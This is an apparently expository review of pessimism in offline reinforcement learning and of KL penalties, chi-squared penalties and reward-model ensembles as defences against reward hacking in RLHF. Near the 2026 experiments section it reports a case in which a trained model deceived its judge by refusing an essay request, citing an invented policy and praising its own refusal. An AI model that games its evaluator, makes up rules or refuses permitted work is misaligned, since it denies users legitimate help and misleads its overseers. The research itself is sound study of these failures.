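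An agent that keeps learning soon corrects its estimate of an overrated action by trying it, but it may never correct an underrated one because it has no reason to try it. An offline learner can't change its choice later, so overrating a bad action can reduce its reward on every future decision. In the bandit example, an optimist adds 1/√n to each arm's average and starts with a lucky arm, whose index is 1.71. If the next 70 or so tries average 0.5, that index drops below the well-tested arm's 0.63 and the optimist switches. If it had to commit to one arm at the start, it would keep the lucky arm for good.

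The value of pessimism depends on whether the agent can still adapt after training, even if all its training data were fixed in advance. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on data from an arm that paid out half the time, then gave them 100 tries with that arm and one that never appeared in the data. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always chose the familiar arm. An agent without a penalty, trained on many guesses about the new arm, tried it briefly and then settled on whichever arm seemed better. This agent lost a little when the new arm was worse and gained much more when it was better.

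### Does the worst case favor pessimism?

Xiao and colleagues question whether pessimism should be preferred even when a learner must commit to a choice. They study rules that rank the arms of a bandit by their average plus α/√n. The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, neutral when α is zero and optimistic when α is positive. The minimax criterion, a common way to compare such rules, ranks them by their expected loss on the problem where each does worst.

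They prove that, for fixed numbers of tries, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are all within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst case, as long as α is not too large in either direction. The worst case depends on the least-tried arm, whose value no rule can determine from the data. To see how this works, suppose we swap the data in the earlier example, so that the 100 arms worth 0.5 have 1,000 tries each and the arm worth 0.6 has only two.

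| Rule | Chance of picking the best arm, if it has 1,000 tries | If it has two tries |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (average − 1/√n) | about 100% | about 0% |
| Neutral (average) | about 0% | 36% |
| Optimistic (average + 1/√n) | about 0% | about 100% |

In the swapped problem, the optimistic rule picks the best arm even if both tries failed, because the arm's bonus alone is 0.71. The pessimistic rule does not pick that arm even if both tries succeeded.

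Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule, there are problems on which it loses many times more than some other rule whose worst-case loss is near-optimal. This ratio grows without limit as the dataset grows. Their proof uses pairs of mirrored two-armed problems, in which favoring one arm helps in one problem and hurts in the other.

The criterion that does favor pessimism divides a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when that arm is known. Under this criterion, the lower-bound rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly. The neutral rule's loss of 0.1 counts heavily when the best arm has 1,000 tries, because its value is then easy to estimate. If the best arm has only two tries, its value is hard to estimate, and the lower-bound rule's loss counts for little.

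This is close to assuming the conclusion, and Xiao and colleagues call it only a characterization of pessimism. It fits with the other guarantees, since Jin and colleagues' bound is small only if the data cover the optimal path, and Rashidinejad and colleagues' only if C* is small. Pessimism suits a learner with reason to think the dataset includes many examples of good behavior, as it might if competent people produced it.

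Xiao and colleagues also give a reason to expect this even when the data are haphazard. Suppose five of ten arms, chosen at random, are tried many times and the other five once each. The pessimist needs only one good arm among the heavily tried ones, while the optimist needs those five to be the worst five, which happens in one of the 252 possible draws. Xiao and colleagues prove that the pessimist has the lower upper bound on loss in at least 251 of the 252 cases. In their simulations of actual losses, the share of problems on which pessimism did best also approached 100% as the number of arms grew. With only two arms, pessimism and optimism each won half the time.

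### Conservative Q-learning

A neural network that controls a robot may never see exactly the same state twice, so there is no count n from which to compute a penalty. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets around this by changing how the network learns its action values, called Q. As *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it out, training minimizes

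α × (average Q of proposed actions − average Q of actions in the data) + prediction error

The proposed actions usually come from the policy that the program is learning. The first term pushes their values down and the values of recorded actions up, while the prediction error, half the average squared gap between Q and its target, keeps Q close to the data. Setting the derivative to zero for a single action shows what the network would learn if it could fit every action separately:

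Q = target − α × (density ratio − 1)

In the restaurant example from the first section, the couple's new habits have a density ratio of 8 for restaurant C and 0.2 for restaurant A, so C's estimated value would drop by 7α and A's would rise by 0.8α. Averaged over the new habits, the estimate falls by about 5.4α. With a large enough α, this average is a lower bound on the value of the policy as a whole, as *Implicit Constraint-Aware Off-Policy Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, but the estimates for some actions may still be too high.

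The formula also distorts the values of familiar actions, such as going to A. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by estimating how common each action is in the data and penalizing only those below a threshold.

Other methods measure uncertainty by how much several trained critics disagree, an approach also used for reward models. *A Tutorial* (2025) lists a practical form of pessimism, a variant of double Q-learning that takes the lower of two critics' values. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) averages ten critics and subtracts a multiple of their spread. The multiple is 0.5 on most tasks but zero on mazes with a humanoid robot.

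### Value penalties or staying near the data

The alternative is to leave the values unchanged and keep the policy close to the one that collected the data. The simplest version, behavior cloning, imitates the recorded actions. Other methods seek high values but penalize departures from those actions. It is not fully settled in theory whether such methods also need pessimism. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) analyzes learning with a KL penalty and leaves the question open for large temperatures, where that penalty is strong.

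Imitation is hard to beat when the data are good. In the simulation from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, conservative Q-learning raised the policy's reward from 24.7% of the optimum to about 92%, but behavior cloning, the many-step counterpart of picking the most-tried arm, reached 96.8%. Behavior cloning stayed at 95–97% even when the simulated data collector acted more randomly, because the most common action in each state was still a good one.

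When good actions are rare in the data, keeping a policy close to the data hurts its performance. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a task in which the best action was the point (0, 0) but the recorded actions clustered around (2, 2). Even with the correct value function, policies penalized for departing from the data stopped short of the best action. In tasks with several cooperating agents, *B3C* (2025) found that a cloning-based method barely improved on the quality of its dataset, while two methods built on conservative Q-learning made large gains on poor data. Giving less weight to imitation sometimes helped, but training often failed to converge.

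Chae and colleagues explain that adjusting that weight may not be enough, because a low weight lets the policy drift toward actions with inflated values and a high one makes it copy mediocre behavior. They therefore combine a loose constraint on the policy with a penalty on the values of unfamiliar actions.

Two 2026 studies that used OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks with recorded data, seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that penalizing the critic's value for the policy's own actions greatly improved results on two hard tasks with stacks of cubes, while subtracting a penalty for distance from the recorded actions did almost nothing. Its full method succeeded 75% of the time across 50 tasks, compared with 68% for the best competing method.

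The value penalty explains only part of that lead, because the two methods also update their policies differently. Adding the penalty to the other method helped much less. Both methods limit how far the policy can move from a cloned starting point, so the experiment tested the value penalty only in combination with such a limit.

*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) relies mainly on imitation. It drops an earlier penalty on the critic's training targets and uses three cloning terms to keep the policy close to the data. It averaged 74.8 on ten groups of tasks, against 52.3 for the next best method. Removing two of the cloning terms cut the average on six test tasks from 63.7 to 7.4, or to 18.7 after retuning.

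The method is still pessimistic in that it uses the lowest of four critics' values to improve the policy and to choose its final actions. But when the critics' training targets also used the lowest value, the average fell to 4.2, possibly because underestimates build up from step to step just as overestimates do. This version was competitive under other settings.

The averages of 75 and 74.8 come from different sets of tasks, so they do not show that the two approaches are equally good. On the tasks the studies share, the results are mixed. ReBRAC-v2 scored 72 on the large humanoid maze, where Dong and colleagues' method scored 54. On a task with two cubes, ReBRAC-v2 scored 8 and Dong and colleagues' method scored 58. The two-cube result does not support value penalties, because Dong and colleagues had switched theirs off for this task after finding that it hurt performance.

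The effect of a penalty depends on its strength. Ni and colleagues added penalties of increasing size to their agent, which normally learns without them. On 12 walking and running datasets, its average score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with a mild one and 57.4 with the strongest. Scores on individual datasets varied far more, and on one with a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

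Researchers usually set these strengths by running trained policies in the simulator and keeping the values that perform best, which a hospital could not do with its patients. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that papers often omit the number of such trials, so their scores partly reflect how much tuning each method received. Tarasov and Katzschmann report that they tried about 600 configurations on six tasks to design their method, then compared 16 pairs of cloning strengths for each group of tasks.

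## KL penalties in language model training

Developers who train a language model on human preferences have a problem similar to the offline learner's. The model can write answers much faster than people can rate them, so the developers first collect a fixed set of comparisons in which raters pick the better of two answers. They train a reward model on these comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The comparisons usually involve answers from the original model, so the scores are less reliable for answers that the original model would rarely write. Developers usually guard against this by penalizing the trained model's KL divergence from the original model, which serves as the reference.

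### The objective and its optimum

Write π₀(x) for the probability that the reference model gives answer x to some prompt, π(x) for the probability under the model in training, and r(x) for the answer's score. Training maximizes

average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β is the price of distance, in units of reward. The best possible π has a simple form:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the score gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

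β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

The couple from the first section can use the same rule. They used to choose A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, and the ratings are 3.7, 4.0 and 4.4 respectively.

| β | A | B | C | KL from old habits | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
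| No change | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 | 3.89 |
| 1 | 40% | 43% | 16% | 0.03 | 3.94 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 32% | 59% | 0.82 | 4.21 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.29 | 4.40 |

If all three restaurants really deserve 4.0 stars, none of these changes gives the couple a better evening. A higher β makes them rely less on the misleading ratings, but C's rating stays at 4.4.

The formula also doesn't account for how reliable a score is. Two answers with the same score and reference probability end up equally likely, even if one score is based on far more evidence, whereas shrinkage would make a larger correction to the score with less evidence.

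### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior over answers, exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. In one of their examples, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r(x)) is that probability, so π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that the text is inoffensive.

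A smaller β makes the same evidence count for more. If one text has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another has a 45% chance, then at β = 1 the first text's probability relative to the second doubles. At β = 0.1 it grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, as if ten independent readers had approved each text.

Under this reading, the penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest score, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. A chatbot that told the same joke every time would be a poor chatbot, even if that joke were the best one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that developers usually want the reward to be a condition the text should meet, not a quantity to increase without limit.

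The prior here describes which answers the model tends to write, whereas the prior in the shrinkage formula described how much options are really worth. The posterior mean in that formula corrected an inflated estimate, but the update here treats the reward as accurate. The proof that a Bayesian needs no second discount for the winner therefore does not apply here. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward model is only a proxy, and that their account gives little guidance on how to choose β.

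### Overoptimization against a gold reward

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how the true value changes as a model moves away from its reference. Human ratings would have cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward, as the true value. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth of them for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

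They used two methods of optimization. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which produces a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. The other method was reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept climbing under both, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

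- Best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The term with b describes the overoptimization, and it was smaller for larger proxies. The best-of-N curve, chosen using data up to N = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10).

With best-of-N, the gold score falls back to its starting level at twice the d of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, this takes about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence to reach a given score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimize.

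Independent normal noise in the proxy would have slowed the rise of the gold score but not reversed it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, because training moves the model's answers away from those the proxy was trained on.

In one experiment, a stronger KL penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but no measurable gain in the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other runs, and warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings. Even without a penalty, their training algorithm limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the model.

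### Enormous errors at little cost

The penalty increases only slightly when a very rare answer becomes somewhat less rare, because of the logarithm in the KL divergence. If some rare answers have enormous errors in their scores, the model can gain a lot of reward with almost no increase in KL.

Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. The model raises the total probability of answers with errors above t to 10/t and scales down the probabilities of the other answers.

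| Error above | Reference probability | New probability | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

The gain in average score stays the same while the KL divergence goes to zero. In the last row, the model behaves like the reference 99,999 times in 100,000, so its answers are hardly better or worse on average, yet its average score is 15 points higher. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, about 0.87, gaining 15 points would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

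Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls more slowly than every exponential. If the scores of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. The proof needs no assumption about how errors relate to quality. It covers language models because each new token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true values are light-tailed, so that the heavy tail comes from the errors, the true value of such policies approaches a level no higher than the reference model's as the KL divergence goes to zero.

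The constant Z in the formula for π* is infinite when the scores are heavy-tailed. The penalized objective then has no maximum for any β.

Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are also independent of the true value. The score is the true value plus the error, so exp(r(x)/β) splits into one factor for each, and the optimum favors high true values exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward and the same β. For example, suppose true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.5, the average score rises by 4, of which 2 points are real and 2 are error. The real share of the gain, one half, equals the weight w in the shrinkage formula. The errors also increase the KL divergence to 4, compared with 2 under a perfect reward.

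In a second theorem, Kwa and colleagues show that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound as β goes to zero. Strictly, the tails must be light enough to keep Z finite for every β, as those of a normal distribution are.

This result can fail when the errors aren't independent of the true values. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get exact scores. The errors average zero and have normal tails, but almost all the highest scores come from overrated middling answers. The average true value of the top-scoring answers therefore stays below 1, however high the score threshold is.

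To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that 1% of the time used the best string they found would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35.

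This suggests light-tailed errors, but sampling reveals little about the far tail, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Light-tailed errors also leave unexplained why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because the features that a reward model overrates may also make an answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

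The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the bad policies, which are one family among many that score well. Bounding the reward rules them out, but doing so by clipping can cause other problems. For example, an agent that trades stocks on clipped profits has no reason to avoid a gigantic loss.

### Penalizing the squared ratio

The trick in the table depends on the logarithm in the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence instead averages the density ratio itself under the new policy, then subtracts 1. For the three rows it is about 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, so the penalty grows rapidly as the answers get rarer.

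*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, uses this divergence to guarantee that the true reward improves. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have some correlation ρ under the reference policy, and it defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), gives the penalty's strength as σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy.

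This number follows from a short argument. If both rewards are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a noise term uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average noise by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Any gain in the proxy beyond √(1 − ρ²) × √χ² must therefore come from the true reward.

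The couple's switch to 80% C has a chi-squared divergence of about 5.4 and raises their average rating by 0.40 stars, or 1.8 standard deviations under their old habits. Suppose the restaurants do differ, and ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with enjoyment over their usual Saturdays. Noise can then explain at most 0.6 × 2.3, or 1.4 standard deviations of the gain, so the switch must be an improvement. At a correlation of 0.5, noise could explain up to 2.0 standard deviations, which is more than the whole gain, so the switch might not be an improvement.

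The argument also works for heavy-tailed noise with finite variance. But applying it takes an estimate of ρ, which requires knowing the true reward of at least some reference behavior.

In tasks with many steps, *Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there, instead of comparing action probabilities one situation at a time. Small differences in actions can lead to large differences in outcomes, as when a slight change in steering puts a car in a ditch. In the paper's experiments, penalties on visits led to higher true reward than penalties on action probabilities in every environment. Chi-squared often did better than KL and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Heavy tails remain a problem for KL even when the penalty compares visits, because Kwa and colleagues' result also applies there. Researchers have since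 applied chi-squared penalties to sampling and preference training.

### Experiments from 2026

Newer experiments replace the reward model with a language model that acts as a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a design like Gao and colleagues'. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained language models against the smaller judges. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually earned close to 9 from their own judge, but the gold judge's scores for all of them fell sharply.

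To test whether a KL penalty would prevent this, Liu and colleagues used the largest such judge, with 14 billion parameters, to train an 8-billion-parameter model with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs ended in reward hacking. A much stronger penalty might still have prevented it. If training reached the optimum in the formula, then even with a weight of 0.1, one extra unit of reward would multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

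The same study shows a weakness of the gold-reward design. Models trained against judges that reason before scoring did very well with the gold judge, but the 8-billion-parameter model had learned to deceive it. When asked for an essay on good habits, the model refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave this response a 9. Liu and colleagues trained these models without a KL penalty, so the study does not show whether one would have prevented this deception.

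Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the training gradient. They assume that true quality changes smoothly between similar answers, so a narrow peak in the reward, where a small change to the answer lowers the reward a lot, is probably an error. The gradient penalty steers the model toward broad, flat regions of high reward without limiting how far it moves from the reference. They tuned the strength of each penalty separately.

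| Task and model size | Source of reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3B | Reward model | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School mathematics, 1.5B | Language-model judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| School mathematics, 0.5B | Language-model judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| School mathematics, 1.5B | Fixed rules | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| School mathematics, 0.5B | Fixed rules | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

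The first row gives win rates against reference answers, and the others give accuracy on test problems. The gradient penalty did best in every comparison. The KL penalty helped wherever a learned model supplied the reward. In one case it prevented a collapse, where the 1.5B model went from solving 37.5% of the problems to 1.9% after training against the judge without a penalty. Where fixed rules checked the answers, there was less to exploit, and the KL penalty made no difference or did harm. Some developers have acted on this. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, while the team behind Kimi kept it to stabilize training.

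Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference is periodically reset to the current model. By the formula, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(x)/β) again, so the optimum after five rounds is the same as with a single penalty one-fifth as strong. In a test on summaries, however, resetting beat every fixed strength they tried. They attribute this to long training between resets, which settles the model in flatter regions. The formula describes the result of perfect optimization, and real training can stop somewhere better or worse.

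Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* how a KL penalty can lower accuracy. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer to each problem and one particular wrong answer. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly.

The formula implies that answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. Suppose the right answer and a wrong one are both accepted and get the same reward. If the reference model gives the right one 40% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time, the ratio stays 8 to 1 at every β, so one in nine accepted answers is wrong both before and after training. At the optimum, KL-penalized training can raise the share of answers that are accepted, but it cannot reduce the fraction of those that are wrong.

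Actual training without a penalty did better than this when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. It was rejected on the other 63, and because all problems share the same network, those rejections made it less likely on every problem. Accuracy reached 0.978. Raising β to 0.3 returned the wrong answers to their share in the base model, and accuracy fell to 0.821.

Part of the loss comes from problems that the base model rarely solved. At β = 0.3, the optimum multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by e^(1/0.3), or about 28. An accepted answer that starts at a probability of 4% therefore reaches only 54%, even though it is correct.

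The penalty's pull toward the base model can also be useful. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, training at a higher learning rate raised that answer's share of accepted answers by 60 percentage points, so returning to the base model's share would have been a large improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach. Their network had about 100,000 parameters and they planted the wrong answers themselves, so the effect sizes may not carry over to large models.

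### Limiting a bad reward or repairing it

Critics object that the penalty does not correct errors in the reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that keeping the model near a reference restricts the optimization of a faulty proxy, gives up some real improvement, and does not address what the objective should be.

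Their alternative compares the policy with the best policy for each reward within a certain distance of the proxy, and trains the model to keep the largest shortfall small. In practice, this adds a bonus to the reward during training, with no explicit KL penalty. The gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training algorithms. A more pessimistic version, which maximized the worst-case reward instead, peaked at only 0.79. Replacing the KL penalty with a correction to the reward can therefore raise the gold score or lower it substantially, depending on the correction.

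The objection is right about what the penalty does, but fixing it requires information developers often lack. Gradient regularization relies on errors forming sharp peaks, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favor a broad region of wrong answers. Wang and colleagues have to set a limit on how far the true reward can be from the proxy. A KL penalty needs only the reference model and a value for β. It also keeps the answers varied, which a perfect reward would not do by itself, and can protect against an adversary who can change the reward within limits.

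Although the penalty has been found to work like early stopping, it is still useful, because stopping at the right moment is valuable and a developer without a gold reward cannot see the peak. With a penalty, the model tends to settle at some distance from the reference instead of drifting for as long as training continues. The developer still has to choose β, and in Gao and colleagues' curves the peak falls at a different distance for each reward model.

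Developers can also combine limiting and repairing by stopping after a short distance, collecting new comparisons of the model's current answers and retraining the reward model. The next stretch of training then starts with a proxy that fits those answers. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate that covering the same total distance d in k rounds would add b × d × log k to the final gold score, provided that a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × b × d. The estimate must fail when the rounds get very short, because the formula implies that the gains grow without limit as retraining becomes more frequent.

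## Penalties for disagreement among reward models

A KL penalty does not account for how reliable each score is. That requires an estimate of the error in each score. Developers commonly get one by training several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. The models tend to agree on answers like those in the data. The data constrain them less on unusual answers, so their scores differ more.

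Suppose ten reward models score two answers. Eight score the first answer at 2 and two score it at −2, while all ten score the second at 1. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining such scores into a single reward.

| Rule | Disputed answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1 |
| Minimum | −2 | 1 |
| Mean − λ × variance, with λ = 0.5 | −0.08 | 1 |

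The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 2.56 for the disputed answer. Ranking by the mean still selects that answer, so eight mistaken models can override two correct ones. Using the minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, but it discards the information in the other models' scores. The third rule resembles a lower confidence bound, but it subtracts a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation. Doubling all the scores would quadruple the penalty, so the right λ depends on the scale of the rewards.

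### Simulated and human preferences

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Most runs used five proxies of 44 million parameters each. They trained the proxies on the same data, varying only the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

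With best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, the mean, the minimum, and the variance penalty all beat single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy, while the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With noisy labels, training on the mean raised disagreement among the reward models about the trained model's answers to roughly two and a half times its starting level, while a variance penalty with λ = 0.1 limited the increase to about 20%.

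Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each for every task, giving 25 per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when the team used one reward model to pick answers or to train a model to produce them, the other reward models scored those answers lower than it did, especially those from a different pretraining run.

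Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked better than ensembles that shared pretraining. On a summarization task with best-of-N sampling, summaries chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained reward models beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining their scores mattered little, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum did worse than the alternatives overall.

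### A bonus or a penalty for the same uncertainty

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one formula. It also shows that another, equally natural derivation gives the opposite sign, so uncertainty raises the reward.

The KL-penalized optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At β = 1, using any one of the eight favorable models would multiply the disputed answer's probability by 7.39 before rescaling, and using either of the other two would multiply it by 0.14.

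The Bayesian reading of KL training treats the multiplier as proportional to the probability that the answer is good. If each of the ten models is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the average of the ten. The average multiplier is 5.94, which corresponds to a score of ln 5.94, or 1.78. The general formula is

optimistic reward = β log(average of exp(r/β))

The value β log E[exp(r/β)] is at least as high as the mean score, because the exponential rises more for a score above the mean than it falls for a score equally far below it. If the uncertainty is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(r/β) is exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes μ + σ²/(2β).

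For the pessimistic version, imagine an adversary who can change how much weight each model gets, in order to make the answer look bad. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence of the new weights from the equal ones. At β = 1, the best move is to raise the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 93%. That lowers the average score to −1.73 and costs 1.27, for a total of −0.46. Hahami and colleagues show that the result is always

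pessimistic reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

With normal uncertainty, the pessimistic reward is μ − σ²/(2β). The optimistic reward, the mean score and the pessimistic reward differ only in how they average the multipliers. The optimistic reward corresponds to the arithmetic mean, the mean score to the geometric mean, and the pessimistic reward to the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest multipliers.

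The plus sign is correct when the reward is the logarithm of a probability, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of inoffensive text. If one classifier puts the chance that a text is inoffensive at 90%, another puts it at 10%, and both are equally credible, the chance is 50%. Averaging the logarithms would give only 30%. But if the reward measures how valuable an answer is, and the developer wants to maximize average value minus the KL penalty, the objective is linear in the reward. Only the mean score then matters, so neither a plus nor a minus sign is justified.

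Using the plus sign also means assuming that the ensemble's distribution is correct, while using the minus sign means assuming that it may be wrong in the most harmful direction. The minus sign also requires an assumption about how wrong the distribution may be. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's penalty coefficient equal to the β of the KL penalty, but they note that the two can differ.

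For the disputed answer, the formulas give these rewards:

| β | Optimistic, exact | Pessimistic, exact | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.78 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 1.94 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

The pessimistic reward approaches the mean of 1.2 as β grows and the minimum of −2 as β shrinks. Coste and colleagues' mean and minimum are therefore limits of the same formula, and their variance penalty, with λ = 1/(2β), approximates it by treating the scores as normally distributed. The approximation fails at β = 0.25 because the ten scores fall into two clumps, far from a normal distribution. It gives −3.92, although no model scored the answer below −2.

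Hahami and colleagues present λ = 1/(2β) as a principled default, but it is far from what worked in practice. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of β = 0.01, for which the default gives λ = 50, but they set λ to 0.1 in the training runs where they tracked disagreement. With five models and β = 0.01, the exact pessimistic reward is at most 0.02 above the lowest of the five models' rewards, so following the theory would amount to using that minimum. Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments to test their default, and until someone does, λ is better treated as a setting to tune.

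### How far to trust the spread

A penalty with a fixed λ works only if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that the spread of its scores matches the size of its errors. If the scores spread half as widely as they should, the variance and the penalty are both a quarter of what they should be. A developer who tunes λ can correct for this without noticing.

Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training method damages calibration because it records a rater's slight preference the same way as near certainty. They suggest keeping the raters' confidence and training the reward model with the Brier score, the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome.

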